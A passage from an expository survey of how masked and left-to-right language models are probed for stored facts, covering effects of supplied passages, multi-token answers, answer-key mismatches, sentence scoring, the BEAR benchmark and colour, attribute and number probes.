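Better evidence comes from CondaQA, a collection of questions about passages that contain negations. Each passage also has edited versions that reword the negation, change what it applies to or remove it. With the altered sentence task, the share of questions answered correctly for every version rose from 3.6% to 11.1% for BERT-large and from 29.6% to 34.0% for RoBERTa-large. These gains are far smaller than the drop in errors on negated LAMA. *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (2022) reports that training BERT-base on dictionary definitions, many of which contain negations, works better than BERTNOT on a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another.

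### Supplying a passage

If a single added word can make the model answer wrongly, a relevant passage should be able to help it answer correctly. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, giving BERT-large four kinds of passage with no further training. An "oracle" passage is the Wikipedia text that LAMA lists as evidence for the fact, cut to at most five sentences, and it often contains the answer. A retrieved passage is the first paragraph that DrQA's search system finds for the question. A generated passage is a continuation of the question written by another language model, which was trained on news. An irrelevant passage is the evidence for another fact with the same relation but a different subject and answer, so it contains a plausible wrong answer.

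| P@1 | Birthplace | Birth date | T-REx | SQuAD | Average over relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large, no passage | 16.1 | 1.4 | 32.3 | 17.4 | 30.5 |
| With irrelevant passage | 14.5 | 1.4 | 31.8 | 17.4 | 30.0 |
| With generated passage | 8.5 | 1.4 | 31.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| With retrieved passage | 43.5 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.3 | 42.8 |
| With oracle passage | 70.6 | 98.1 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
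| DrQA | 48.6 | 42.9 | 25.8 | 37.5 | 27.2 |

When an ordinary search system supplies the passages, BERT-large roughly matches DrQA on Google-RE and SQuAD and clearly beats it on T-REx, although DrQA was trained to extract answers from text and BERT was not. DrQA can only return words from the passage, but BERT can also use hints to reach an answer the passage doesn't contain. In one example, the retrieved paragraph includes the fact that Giacomo Tedesco is a footballer but not the position. With this paragraph, BERT-large changes its answer from "center" to "midfielder", which is correct but is also the most common answer for footballers.

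Retrieved passages can also make answers worse. For "Interleukin 6 is a subclass of [MASK]", a paragraph about exercise and muscles changes the top answer from "proteins" to "insulin". Across T-REx, adding a retrieved passage corrected a wrong answer on 17.2% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 6.3%. When the passage did not contain the answer, it made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected (3.9% against 3.2% of all questions).

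The tiny effect of irrelevant passages is surprising given the damage from misprimes, but it depends on how BERT receives the passage. In these experiments, a separator token came between the question and the passage, and BERT's segment vectors marked them as two different texts. When Petroni and colleagues joined the two into one text, irrelevant passages lowered P@1 by 12.4 points, or about 41% of the original score. That is much closer to the damage from misprimes, which were in the same text as the question.

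Petroni and colleagues attribute this protection to next-sentence prediction, the part of BERT's training that teaches it to tell whether one passage follows another. This might help it disregard unrelated text. BERT classified 89% to 93% of the retrieved passages as belonging with the question, but only 10% to 14% of the irrelevant ones. The higher a passage scored on this classification, the more it changed the probability of the correct answer. RoBERTa, which is trained without next-sentence prediction, performed worse with irrelevant passages, and separating the texts helped it less.

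The explanation is plausible but unproven. The classifier's output does not feed into the word prediction, so both may just reflect how similar the passage and the question are. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in other ways, including its lack of segment vectors. A direct test would train two versions of BERT that differ only in the next-sentence task. The classifier would be an imperfect filter in any case, since it accepted at least 95% of the generated passages even though they lowered accuracy. It checks whether a text fits the question, so it can accept a false passage as readily as a true one if the false one is fluent.

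When the model is given a good passage, the task becomes reading comprehension. This is clearest for birth dates. BERT-large gets 1.4% of them right from memory and 98.1% when the passage probably contains the date, so it can read dates it has not stored. Cao and colleagues found in 2021 that most of the benefit of retrieved text comes from passages that state or give away the answer. The sensitivity to nearby words that makes misprimes so damaging helps here, because copying a word of the right type from the passage is usually correct.

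When a model reads a passage before answering, the search may have found the wrong passage, or the model may answer from what it has stored instead. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examines conflicts between passages and stored knowledge in newer language models. It finds that the phrasing of the question, and even unrelated prose in the prompt, can change which source determines the answer. The model can also miss a negation in the passage. On CondaQA, even the retrained RoBERTa-large answers only about a third of the questions correctly on every version of a passage.

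## The answer slot: one token and one accepted answer

The cased version of BERT-base, which distinguishes capital letters, cannot give "Togo" as the answer at a single [MASK], however much it has learned about the country. A mask holds one token, and the cased vocabulary has no token for "Togo", only the pieces "To" and "##go". The uncased vocabulary has "togo" as a single token. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) report in *BEAR* that a one-token limit excludes 32% of 194 country names for the cased version and 27% for the uncased version. They report 88% for RoBERTa, but its vocabulary has different tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it, so that figure may depend on which form they looked up.

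LAMA leaves out multi-token names. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) estimates that more than 75% of the facts in Wikidata involve such names.

### Filling several masks

A prompt can include one mask for each token in the name, but BERT produces a separate list of probabilities for each mask. Shen, Quach and colleagues (2020) point out in *Blank Language Models* that masked language models learn to predict hidden tokens independently of one another.

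Choosing the most likely token for each mask separately can produce a place that doesn't exist. Suppose a model's training text makes three birthplaces likely for someone: New York (40%), San Diego (30%) and San Jose (30%). The most likely token is "San" (60%) at the first of two masks and "York" (40%) at the second, which gives "San York".

BERT-style models make errors of this kind. In one of Jiang's examples, the model fills three masks for Barack Obama's profession with "United of president". Filling the masks one at a time helps, because each prediction can then depend on the earlier ones. In the invented example, the model would start with "San" and continue with "Diego" or "Jose", which gives a real city, though still not the most likely one. Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step, so "New" could remain after the first step and lead to "New York".

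BERT also sees few long gaps in training. If training hides 15% of the tokens at random, the chance of hiding all five tokens in a given run of five is $0.15^5$, or about 1 in 13,000. For this reason, *Logion* (2023), which uses BERT to restore damaged Greek texts, trained extra versions of its model for gaps of two, three, four and five tokens. *PMI-Masking* (2020) suggests a related problem, that BERT can often restore one piece of a long word from the other pieces, so training does less to make it learn the word as a whole.

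Even a good method for filling the masks needs to know how many there should be. Jiang and colleagues tried every number from one to five in English and kept the answer with the highest confidence, which they computed as

$$v(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log c_k$$

where $m$ is the number of masks and $c_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token. Each extra token adds a negative number, so the sum tends to favour short answers. Dividing by $m$ would seem to correct this, but it made the results worse.

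They tested these methods on up to 1,000 facts for each of 46 relations, in 23 languages. They accepted any recorded object and any of its alternative names. The table gives accuracy in English, in per cent:

| Model and method | All answers | One token | Several tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English BERT-base, all masks at once | 17.9 | 31.2 | 5.9 |
| English BERT-base, one mask at a time | 10.5 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
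| Multilingual BERT, all masks at once | 13.6 | 22.4 | 5.6 |
| Multilingual BERT, one mask at a time | 12.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
| Multilingual BERT, one at a time with beam search | 10.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

BERT-base does about as well on one-token answers as it did on LAMA, but it gets 1 in 17 of the longer answers right. Beam search doubles multilingual BERT's accuracy on long answers, and the model now names New Delhi instead of Rajasthan as the capital of India. But the same search loses more than half of the short answers the model had right, because it finds longer phrases with higher confidence. For example, it replaces "Spanish" with "his own words" as the language that the singer Enrique Iglesias used.

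When Jiang and colleagues supplied the right number of masks, accuracy rose by 75% on average across languages. Guessing the answer's length is therefore a large part of the problem, but even with this help, multilingual BERT got fewer than 20% of the English questions right.

They also sorted a sample of multilingual BERT's English answers by type of error. About 22% repeated all or part of the subject, as in "Malin Reuterwall plays with the Reuterwall team". Another 18% were uninformative, such as "Switzerland is named after him", and 6% were not words. Only 17% named a wrong entity of the kind most common among LAMA's errors.

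### Whether longer names are also harder facts

Filling masks may explain only part of the drop from 31.2% to 5.9%. LAMA's one-token answers are frequent words, so they tend to be countries and big cities, while longer names include villages and minor organizations. BERT may have learned fewer facts about these.

A left-to-right model can help separate the two explanations because it writes a name token by token and can stop after any token. In *KAMEL*, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) tested five such models, but no masked language models, on 46,800 questions about 234 relations, with answers averaging nearly five tokens. Up to ten worked examples came before each question, and the model could list several answers.

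They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the model gives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In one example, Wikidata lists five languages for the actress Natalie Portman. A model that gives three of them and one wrong language has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 67%.

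The best model, OPT-13b, has 13 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as BERT-base. It scored 52.9% on LAMA but only 24.0% on the same relations in KAMEL, and 17.6% on all of KAMEL. Always giving the most frequent answer would score 9.7%.

OPT-13b has no masks to fill, so something else must explain its drop. KAMEL differs from LAMA in several ways. Its subjects are often obscure, it leaves out questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, and about 9% of its questions have several correct answers. The result doesn't show how much each difference matters, but it makes it unlikely that even a perfect method of filling masks would raise BERT's accuracy on long names to its accuracy on short ones.

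### Right answers that count as wrong

Limiting answers to one token at least makes them easy to check, since a program only has to compare two strings. But a string can differ from the accepted answer and still be right. These five examples come from the list that Petroni and colleagues published for BERT-large, with log-probabilities converted to percentages:

| Prompt | Top answer | Accepted answer |
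| --- | --- | --- |
| English bulldog is a subclass of … | dogs (74%) | dog (9%) |
| Pope Clement VII has the position of … | cardinal (9%) | pope (7%) |
| Gordon Scholes is a member of the … political party | Labour (27%) | Labor (6%) |
| The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in … | Manila (4%) | Philippines (3%) |
| Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with … | India (5%) | Uganda (4%) |

The first is purely an error of the test. "A subclass of dogs" is better English than "a subclass of dog", and BERT-large gave "dogs" a high probability. In the second, the model's second choice was "Pope", at 8%. The combined probability of "Pope" and "pope" is higher than that of "cardinal", but LAMA counts the two spellings as separate answers.

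In the Labour example, the string alone doesn't show whether BERT-large's answer is wrong or just spelled differently. Scholes was an Australian politician, and the Australian party spells its name "Labor", so the answer may refer to this party with the more common spelling. But the model's second choice was "Conservative", which suggests that it may have been ranking British parties, in which case the answer is wrong.

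Manila is the capital of the Philippines, so the model's answer for the television show is in the right country but differs from the accepted one in level of detail. India has diplomatic relations with Kenya, so that answer is also true.

Petroni and colleagues printed 23 randomly picked examples from T-REx, and BERT-large's top answer differs from the accepted one in 15 of them. "IBM" as the developer of the JDK and "water" as a component of sodium sulfide are hard to defend, but "dogs", "Manila" and "India" are reasonable answers.

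 Fifteen is too few for a reliable estimate, but it suggests that the share of such cases isn't negligible.

BERT-large does worse on the common-sense questions from ConceptNet, where its top answer matches the accepted one in only one of the ten printed examples. But some of its other answers are also true. It completes "Birds have [MASK]" with "wings" where the accepted answer is "feathers", and "Skills can be [MASK]" with "acquired" instead of "taught". Its score of 19.2 on this part of LAMA is therefore a poor measure of how often it produces a false statement.

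Accepting alternative names corrects only some of this. In KAMEL, it raised OPT-13b's score from 16.1% to 17.6%. X-FACTR also accepts them, but 2.4% of the sampled English answers were correct and missing from its list. Another 7% were related to the accepted answer and possibly true, such as "Germany" for a musician's workplace when the accepted answer was the German town of Melsungen. The answers classed as wrong entities also include a true one, that Austria maintains diplomatic relations with the United States.

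### Questions with more than one reading

For the prompt "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in [MASK]", BERT-large's top four predictions are "Manila", "Philippines", "February" and "December", in that order. Either a place or a date fits the sentence, and the prompt doesn't indicate which one the answer key contains.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models as Fact Checkers?*, ran into this problem when they used BERT-large to check claims. In their simplest version, a program hides the last word of a claim, BERT fills the gap, and the claim is accepted if the two words match. For the true claim "Tim Roth was born in 1961", BERT predicts "London", so the program rejects it. London is also a correct answer, since Roth comes from Dulwich, a part of the city. For "Chile is a country", BERT predicts "democracy".

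Whenever a "was born in" claim should have ended in a year, BERT gave a place instead. Lee and colleagues trace this to Wikipedia's style, which puts birth dates in brackets, as in "Tim Roth (born 14 May 1961)", and uses "was born in" for places. They conclude that a question about the year should imitate the brackets. The fault is in the question, so an answer such as "London" does not show whether BERT has stored the year.

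### Why many-to-many relations suffer most

In a many-to-many relation, even a clear question has several true answers. Germany, for example, borders nine countries. Suppose a model has learned all nine and ranks them above everything else, in no particular order. If the test accepts only Poland, the model has a one in nine chance of being marked correct, so it would score about 11% on questions like this despite knowing every answer.

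LAMA removes a subject's other correct objects before scoring, so this model would score 100% if the data listed all nine neighbours. But LAMA can remove only the objects in its data, which is a sample of the facts for each relation. Kalo and Fichtel found that only 1,035 of the 31,479 questions in the T-REx part list more than one correct answer, although 16 of its 41 relations are many-to-many. So most of the other true answers probably remain in the ranking. "India" counted against BERT-large in the Kenya example only if LAMA doesn't include that pair.

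This only partly explains why BERT-large scored 24.3 on many-to-many relations and 34.2 on many-to-one relations. OPT-13b and the other models in KAMEL also did much worse on questions with several answers, with F1 scores mostly between 1% and 5%, even though the test accepted every recorded answer. Kalo and Fichtel attribute part of this gap to their worked examples, which often contained only one answer and so did little to prompt the model to list more.

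### Scoring whole sentences

The length and spelling of names are easier to handle if the model doesn't have to produce the answer. Researchers can write out a sentence for each possible answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and check which sentence the model assigns the highest probability.

A left-to-right model gives the probability of a sentence directly, by multiplying the probability of each token given those before it. A masked language model has no such figure. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. They mask each token in turn, record the log-probability of the original token, and add up the results:

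$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid S_{\setminus t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the $t$-th of the sentence's $n$ tokens, and $S_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with that token masked. The sum is called "pseudo" because each token's score depends on all the other tokens, so the sum is not the logarithm of a true probability.

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that this formula gives far too high a score to words that the tokenizer splits. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". BERT can easily predict each piece from the other two, so all three get high scores, even in a sentence where the word is surprising.

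Their correction also masks the pieces of the same word that come after the one being scored:

$$\text{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(S) = \sum_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P(s_{w_t} \mid S_{\setminus s_{w_{t'}},\, t' \ge t})$$

where $s_{w_t}$ is the $t$-th piece of word $w$. To score "so", the program hides all three pieces. To score "##uven", it shows "so" and hides the rest, and to score "##ir", it shows both earlier pieces.

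With some invented probabilities, the effect looks like this:

| Word | Probability of each piece | Sum of logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "gift", one token | 2% | −3.9 |
| "souvenir", original formula | 95%, 99%, 99% | −0.1 |
| "souvenir", corrected formula | 0.1%, 60%, 99.9% | −7.4 |

The original formula makes "souvenir" look almost certain and far more likely than "gift". The corrected one reverses the order.

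Kauf and Ivanova tested both formulas on short sentences with BERT-base. The original formula gave longer sentences higher scores, although longer sentences should be less probable on average. The corrected formula removed this anomaly, and its scores agreed much better with word frequencies and with the scores from GPT-2, a left-to-right model.

However, the correction applies only within words. BERT still predicts "Buenos" with "Aires" unmasked, and vice versa, so multi-word names can keep some of their unearned advantage. The number of synonyms also affects the score, because a model must divide its probability between words such as "computer" and "laptop". Kauf and Ivanova therefore expect the score to work best for closely matched sentences or multiple-choice questions.

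### BEAR and its results

BEAR is a multiple-choice test of this kind, with 7,731 facts from 60 relations. In 46 of the relations, several subjects share an answer, and the model chooses among 5 to 25 candidates, about 23 on average. The other 14 relations are one-to-one and have up to 60 candidates. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often, so a model that always gives the same answer scores no better than chance.

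Wiland and colleagues built the collection to avoid LAMA's other faults. They kept only questions with a single correct answer and dropped relations that change quickly, such as where a person lives. They removed subjects whose names contain the answer. They also favoured well-known subjects, because LAMA's random sampling had filled it with obscure ones. For example, Antarctica is so often the answer to LAMA's questions about continents partly because Wikidata lists many small islands there. Each relation has three templates, and the score is the average over them.

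In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) added two more templates per relation and tested newer models. The table gives percentage accuracy from both studies. Random guessing would score 4.7%.

| Model | Type | Three templates | Five templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **100 to 150 million parameters** | | | |
| BERT-base | masked | 18.4 | 18.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | masked | 16.4 | 16.0 |
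| ModernBERT-base | masked | – | 16.8 |
| OPT-125m | left-to-right | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2 | left-to-right | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| **270 to 400 million parameters** | | | |
| BERT-large | masked | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 21.5 | 21.1 |
| ModernBERT-large | masked | – | 22.0 |
| OPT-350m | left-to-right | 19.6 | 19.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | left-to-right | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 270M | left-to-right | – | 15.5 |

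All of these models do far better than chance but still get about four in five questions wrong, even though the subjects are well known and the correct answer is on the list. Spelling and multiple true answers can explain only a few of these errors, so most come from the models themselves.

RoBERTa-large scores higher than BERT-large here, although it scored lower on LAMA with every choice of template. The T-REx facts in LAMA may have favoured BERT, because they are matched to Wikipedia sentences and Wikipedia makes up most of BERT's training text. ModernBERT was trained on hundreds of times as much text as BERT, yet its base version scores lower than BERT-base and its large version beats BERT-large by less than three points.

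Masked language models do slightly better than left-to-right models of the same size. Wiland and colleagues suggest that using the text on both sides of a masked word helps a model learn facts. Differences in training text could also produce a gap this small. Size matters much more. Llama 2, a left-to-right model with 13 billion parameters, scored 66.9%.

Wording also matters. BERT-base loses about 80% of its accuracy on capitals when the template changes from "The capital of [X] is [Y]" to "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", while the Llama 2 models lose no accuracy.

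Accuracy also drops if the program scores only the answer's tokens instead of the whole sentence. The full score includes how well the model can restore "Uganda" in "The capital of [MASK] is Kampala", so it can draw on the association in both directions. Scoring the whole sentence may also reduce prompt bias, because a popular answer such as "London" doesn't make an unrelated subject easier to restore. But it takes more computing time. A ten-token sentence with 60 candidates requires about 600 runs of the model, while LAMA needs one.

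### Recognizing an answer instead of producing it

A model can pass BEAR's question about Uganda without being able to name Kampala. It only has to assign a higher probability to the sentence with Kampala than to the sentences with the other listed answers. If the alternatives are Thimphu and Buenos Aires, a vague association between Kampala and East Africa may be enough. The list also excludes fillers that are not answers at all, such as a comma in a question about colour, so BEAR can't measure how often a model would produce one.

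Accuracy therefore depends on the list of candidate answers as well as the model. On BEAR's one-to-one relations, GPT-2 large chose correctly 49% of the time when Kissling and colleagues gave it five candidates, but only about 20% of the time in Wiland's test with the full list, even though its stored facts were the same.

A list of possible answers also doesn't prevent a model from guessing based on names. BEAR's filter removes items whose names overlap with the answer, such as the Apple Watch in questions about manufacturers, but a model can still guess France from a French-looking name. Wiland and colleagues write that their design forces models to rely solely on stored knowledge, but this filter doesn't guarantee that.

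BEAR avoids some of LAMA's difficulties only by excluding the questions that cause them. It has no many-to-many relations and no dates or numbers. KAMEL includes both, and OPT-13b's answers for people's birth years were off by 59 years on average. Someone who asks a model when a person was born usually has no list of candidate answers to give it, and could not tell from a high BEAR score whether the model can supply the year.

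## Colour and other attributes: when the model does not answer the question

The prompt "Balloons are [MASK]" does not specify that the answer should be a colour. "Red" fits the gap, but so do many other adjectives. A word that fits the sentence but is not the kind of answer wanted is a non-answer. Unlike a wrong answer, such as "IBM" for the developer of the JDK, a non-answer does not show how the model would have answered the intended question.

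The model also sometimes fails to answer questions about people and companies, but a phrase like "was born in" narrows the options to places and dates. Colours, sizes and shapes are harder to ask for, because English usually states them with "is" and an adjective, the same pattern it uses for almost everything else one can say about an object.

### Asking what balloons are

*ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (Apidianaki and Garí Soler, 2021) tests BERT on the properties of 509 nouns. The answer key comes from a psychological study in which 725 people listed features of everyday things. The key includes only the features that are a single adjective, 1,592 in total, or about three per noun.

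The study used eleven templates. Eight used a singular or plural noun, either in a plain statement ("balloons are [MASK]") or with "usually", "generally" or "can be". The other three began "most balloons are", "all balloons are" and "some balloons are". The scoring was lenient, since a noun counted as a success if any one of its listed properties was among BERT's top fillers.

The best result came from BERT-large with the template "most balloons are [MASK]": its top ten predictions included a listed property for 287 nouns (56.4%). BERT-base did best with "balloons are usually [MASK]", at 222 nouns. The first prediction was rarely a listed property. In a sample of 90 nouns for which the paper gives counts, BERT-large's first prediction was a listed property for 15.

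Plural templates generally worked better than singular ones, probably because they are more natural. "Apples are red" appears more than three times as often as "an apple is red" in Google's counts of word sequences. Two of the singular templates did worse than a baseline that lists the words most often found before the noun.

For "all balloons are [MASK]", the top ten fillers were "empty", "free", "flown", "filled", "lit", "inflated", "green", "destroyed", "closed" and "used". Most of these describe a balloon's state or something that can happen to it. The human list includes "colourful", "large" and "round", but none of these is in BERT's top ten. "Green" is the only colour, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that BERT has learned that balloons are green, since the prompt didn't specify that the answer should be a colour.

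### True properties that the list leaves out

A low score on this test doesn't mean that the other fillers are false. For mittens, the list has "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT suggests colours such as "white" and "red" and shapes such as "thick" and "thin". For bombs, "deadly" counts as a miss because the list has "lethal". Apidianaki and Garí Soler therefore asked two postgraduates in linguistics to judge BERT-large's fillers for the 90 nouns directly:

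| Fillers for "most … are [MASK]" | First filler (90) | First ten (900) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right according to annotator 1 | 57 | 426 |
| Right according to annotator 2 | 45 | 291 |
| Right according to both | 39 | 224 |
| On the human list | 15 | 89 |

Both annotators accepted the first filler for 43% of the nouns, more than twice the share counted as correct under the list. They often disagreed, because it is often unclear whether an adjective names a property or only a passing state. Even their judgements don't give a rate of non-answers, since "wrong" covers both false properties and words that aren't properties at all.

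The comparison with the list is also unfair in another way. Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, point out that psychologists ask people outright for the properties of a thing, which one can't do with a model that only fills gaps. They tried to narrow the question by starting each sentence with "Everyone knows that". These are some of the failures they chose to print:

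| Everyone knows that … | People | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a hamster is | small, alive, cute, white, black | dead, real, dangerous, involved | cute, adorable, harmless, alive |
| a motorcycle has | wheels, seats, lights, brakes, gears | crashed, arrived, died, power | wheels, brakes, horsepower, power |
| an anchor has a | chain, cable, rope, point | purpose, life, weakness, soul | job, personality, voice, story |
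| a sock is made of | cotton, fabric, cloth, material, wool | cotton, rubber, wool, leather, plastic | cotton, wool, fabric, rubber, material |

"Has" can introduce a part of the motorcycle or form a past tense, and BERT-large's fillers mostly fit the past tense. RoBERTa-large's fillers seem to fit a television anchor. "Made of" is hard to misread, and all the fillers for the sock are materials, though rubber is a strange one.

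The models did much better when Weir and colleagues reversed the question, giving the properties and asking for the thing that has them. BERT-large completes "A [MASK] flies" with "moth", but it switches to "helicopter" when the sentence adds that the thing is made of metal, has rotors, has a pilot and is noisy. So BERT associates helicopters with these properties, whether or not it would list them after "a helicopter has". The reversed question is easier in some respects, since it supplies several clues and the gap can only take a noun.

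Quantifiers are an even clearer example of BERT predicting a word that fits the grammar but does not answer the question. Apidianaki and Garí Soler also masked the first word of sentences such as "[MASK] balloons are colourful" to test whether BERT distinguishes properties that hold for all members of a class from those that hold for some. BERT-large's top prediction was "the" in more than 70% of the sentences, which does not indicate whether the property holds for all members or some.

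One can ignore "the" and compare only how BERT-large ranks "all" and "some". It ranked "all" higher for 55% of the properties that hold for all or most members, and for 65% of those that hold for fewer. This comparison always produces an answer, but here the answer does not reflect how general the property is.

### Naming the attribute

Instead of asking for the value of an attribute, such as "heavy", a prompt can ask for its name, such as "weight". Beloucif and Biemann, in *How can BERT Understand High-level Semantics?*, tried this in a short position paper with 19 hand-picked prompts. By their count, BERT-large gave the right information in six. These are five of the prompts:

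| Prompt | BERT-large's top fillers | Wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [MASK] such as gold, silver and copper | metals, elements, metal | metals |
| Gold, [MASK] and iron | silver, copper, tin | silver |
| What's heavier, and thus has a higher [MASK], gold or silver? | value, grade, weight | density |
| What's heavier or [MASK], gold or silver? | lighter, heavier, stronger | denser |
| To know which is heavier, gold or silver, you need their [MASK] | mostly punctuation marks | density |

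BERT-large did well on categories and their members but badly on the names of attributes. Nineteen prompts are too few to estimate a rate, though, and some of the expected answers are disputable. "Lighter" is the obvious completion of "heavier or", and in a similar question about whether Brazil or Argentina is "larger or [MASK]", the accepted answer is the opposite, "smaller". "Weight" is also a sensible answer to what a heavier object has more of.

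BERT probably predicts punctuation in the last row because the prompt, as printed, has no full stop, so the mask is where written English nearly always has a punctuation mark. The prediction fits the text but gives no information about metals. LAMA's prompts put a full stop after a final mask, which makes this kind of non-answer less likely.

Beloucif and Biemann followed this with a larger study, *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Semantic Attributes and their Values* (2021). They combined 15 sentence patterns with Wikidata entries to make 18,327 statements, and tested BERT and RoBERTa on a sample of 120. This time they gave credit for any filler related to the attribute, and compared the models with one person who filled the same gaps. The person did far better than either model, and RoBERTa did better than BERT.

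The clearest numbers come from one pattern, "[city] is denser, thus it has more [MASK]", tested with ten cities. Beloucif and Biemann counted how many of the top three fillers for each city were related to population density, and found 2 out of 30 for BERT and 10 out of 30 for RoBERTa. BERT's most common suggestions were "vegetation", "forests" and "density". The first two would suit a sentence about a dense landscape, and the prompt does not make clear that "denser" refers to people. "Density" appears for seven of the ten cities, but the count evidently includes only words for people, such as "inhabitants".

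The results here depend as much on the scoring as on the model. The larger study gives credit for "lighter" as a completion of "heavier or", while the position paper counts it as a failure. RoBERTa's lead over BERT on the cities is more reliable evidence, because both models were given the same prompts and scored by the same rule.

### Counting legs

A prompt about a number can make the type of answer much clearer. *Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced NumerSense, a collection of sentences such as "A bird usually has [MASK] legs". Its 1,131 basic questions cover objects, animals, geometry and other topics. The test ranks only twelve words from the model's vocabulary, "no" and the numbers from "zero" to "ten".

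BERT-large got 37.6% of the basic questions right and RoBERTa-large got 45.9%. People who couldn't look anything up got 89.7% right on a sample of the questions. BERT-large predicts that birds have four legs, which is wrong but does answer the question.

To find out why the model predicted "four", Lin and colleagues replaced the animal with each of 1,000 random words. For "a [random word] usually has [MASK] legs", BERT-large still gave "four" an average probability of 39%, followed by "two" at 18% and "three" at 10%. This is another example of prompt bias, because the template itself leads the model to predict a number and makes "four" the most likely one.

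Small changes to the sentence can also change the number the model predicts. In a question about wheels, BERT correctly answers "four", but adding "round" changes the answer to "two". When Lin and colleagues added 2,014 such altered questions to the collection, BERT-large's score fell to 27.2% and RoBERTa-large's to 35.7%. Further training on about 10,500 sentences with their number words masked raised the scores on the basic questions to 50.0% and 54.1%, still far below the human level.

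Even when a question asks for a number, the model can put most of its probability on words that aren't numbers. For "all [random word] have [MASK] sides", RoBERTa-large's top three fillers were "two" (16.6%), "no" (2.9%) and "three" (2.3%). If each of the other nine number words also had 2.3%, all twelve would total only about 43%, so more than half of the probability must have gone to other words. The model may do better with real subjects, since random ones make strange sentences, but the NumerSense score would look the same either way.

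### Three ways to ask about a lemon

Anyone who wants to know what colour a model gives to lemons has to decide how much of the question to put in the sentence and how much in the scoring:

| Prompt | Words that can win | What "yellow" in first place would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Lemons are [MASK]." | The whole vocabulary | Yellow is the likeliest thing for a text to say about lemons |
| "The color of a lemon is [MASK]." | The whole vocabulary | The prompt conveys that a colour is wanted, and yellow is the likeliest one |
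| "The color of a lemon is [MASK]." | Eleven colour words | Yellow is likelier than ten other colours |

Failure in the first row is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the colour, because a person who knows that lemons are yellow could still complete the sentence with "sour". Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Obvious*, asked GPT-3, a left-to-right model, to list ten adjectives for each of various objects. For lemons, it began with "tart", "acidic", "sweet", "juicy" and "smooth". These suit a lemon, but they are also the first five adjectives in the worked example about kiwis that came before the question, and GPT-3 gave the same five for a cap and a cape.

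The design in the second row, which is the rarest, uses a prompt that clearly calls for a colour but lets the model answer with any word. Malik and Johansson (2023), in *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation*, used prompts such as "The color of this banana is [MASK]" without restricting the vocabulary, and report that the models generally responded with colours. But those models had been trained on images as well as text, and received an image with the prompt. There seems to be no published list of a text-only BERT's answers to unrestricted colour prompts, so it is unknown how often it would answer with something other than a colour.

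Most colour tests use the third design. In *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language*, Norlund, Hagström and Johansson (2021) put questions such as "What is the color of a lemon?" in 13 wordings and accepted only eleven colour words as answers. BERT-base still chose the typical colour only about a quarter of the time. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) uses prompts of the form "A picture of a [MASK] banana", which test colour only because the possible answers are limited to a list of nine colours.

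*What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?* (Hagström and Johansson, 2022) also used a broader list of 614 possible answers to questions about what things look like, have or are made of. This list excludes commas and articles, but it still allows the model to answer with a material or a size when the question is about colour.

### What a candidate set removes

Restricting the answers to a set $C$ of colours amounts to rescaling the model's probabilities:

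$$p_C(\text{yellow}) = \frac{p(\text{yellow})}{\sum_{c \in C} p(c)}$$

The denominator is the total probability that the model assigns to the eleven colours. If the colours together receive 1% and yellow receives 0.4%, yellow's restricted score is 40%. The score is also 40% if the colours together receive 90% and yellow receives 36%, even though the model has hardly answered the question in the first case and has answered it in the second.

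Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, show how large the effect can be. They asked BERT for the categories of 576 things with prompts like "A car is a [MASK]". The accepted category ranked first for 23.1% of them when BERT could choose from its whole vocabulary, and for 67.5% when it was limited to nine candidate categories. For a car, BERT's first choice is "car", followed by "vehicle" and "driver". Because "car" is not among the candidates, "vehicle" moves to first place and the answer is scored as correct.

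Some of that gain comes from removing true answers that the test marks wrong, rather than from hiding non-answers. For example, BERT's first choice for a bedbug is "animal", which is true, but the expected answer is "insect". Restricting the list removes such alternatives, which makes the score fairer.

It also makes the task much easier, as a comparison with word2vec shows. This older system stores one fixed vector per word and cannot read a question. Ravichander and colleagues took the category whose vector was closest to the thing's vector. This was right 60.6% of the time with nine categories to choose from, and 3.5% of the time with an open vocabulary. BERT's 67.5% is therefore only seven points above what general word association achieves. When the prompt changed to the plural ("cars are [MASK]"), BERT's score on the nine candidates fell to 44.1%, and it ranked "trees" above "vehicles".

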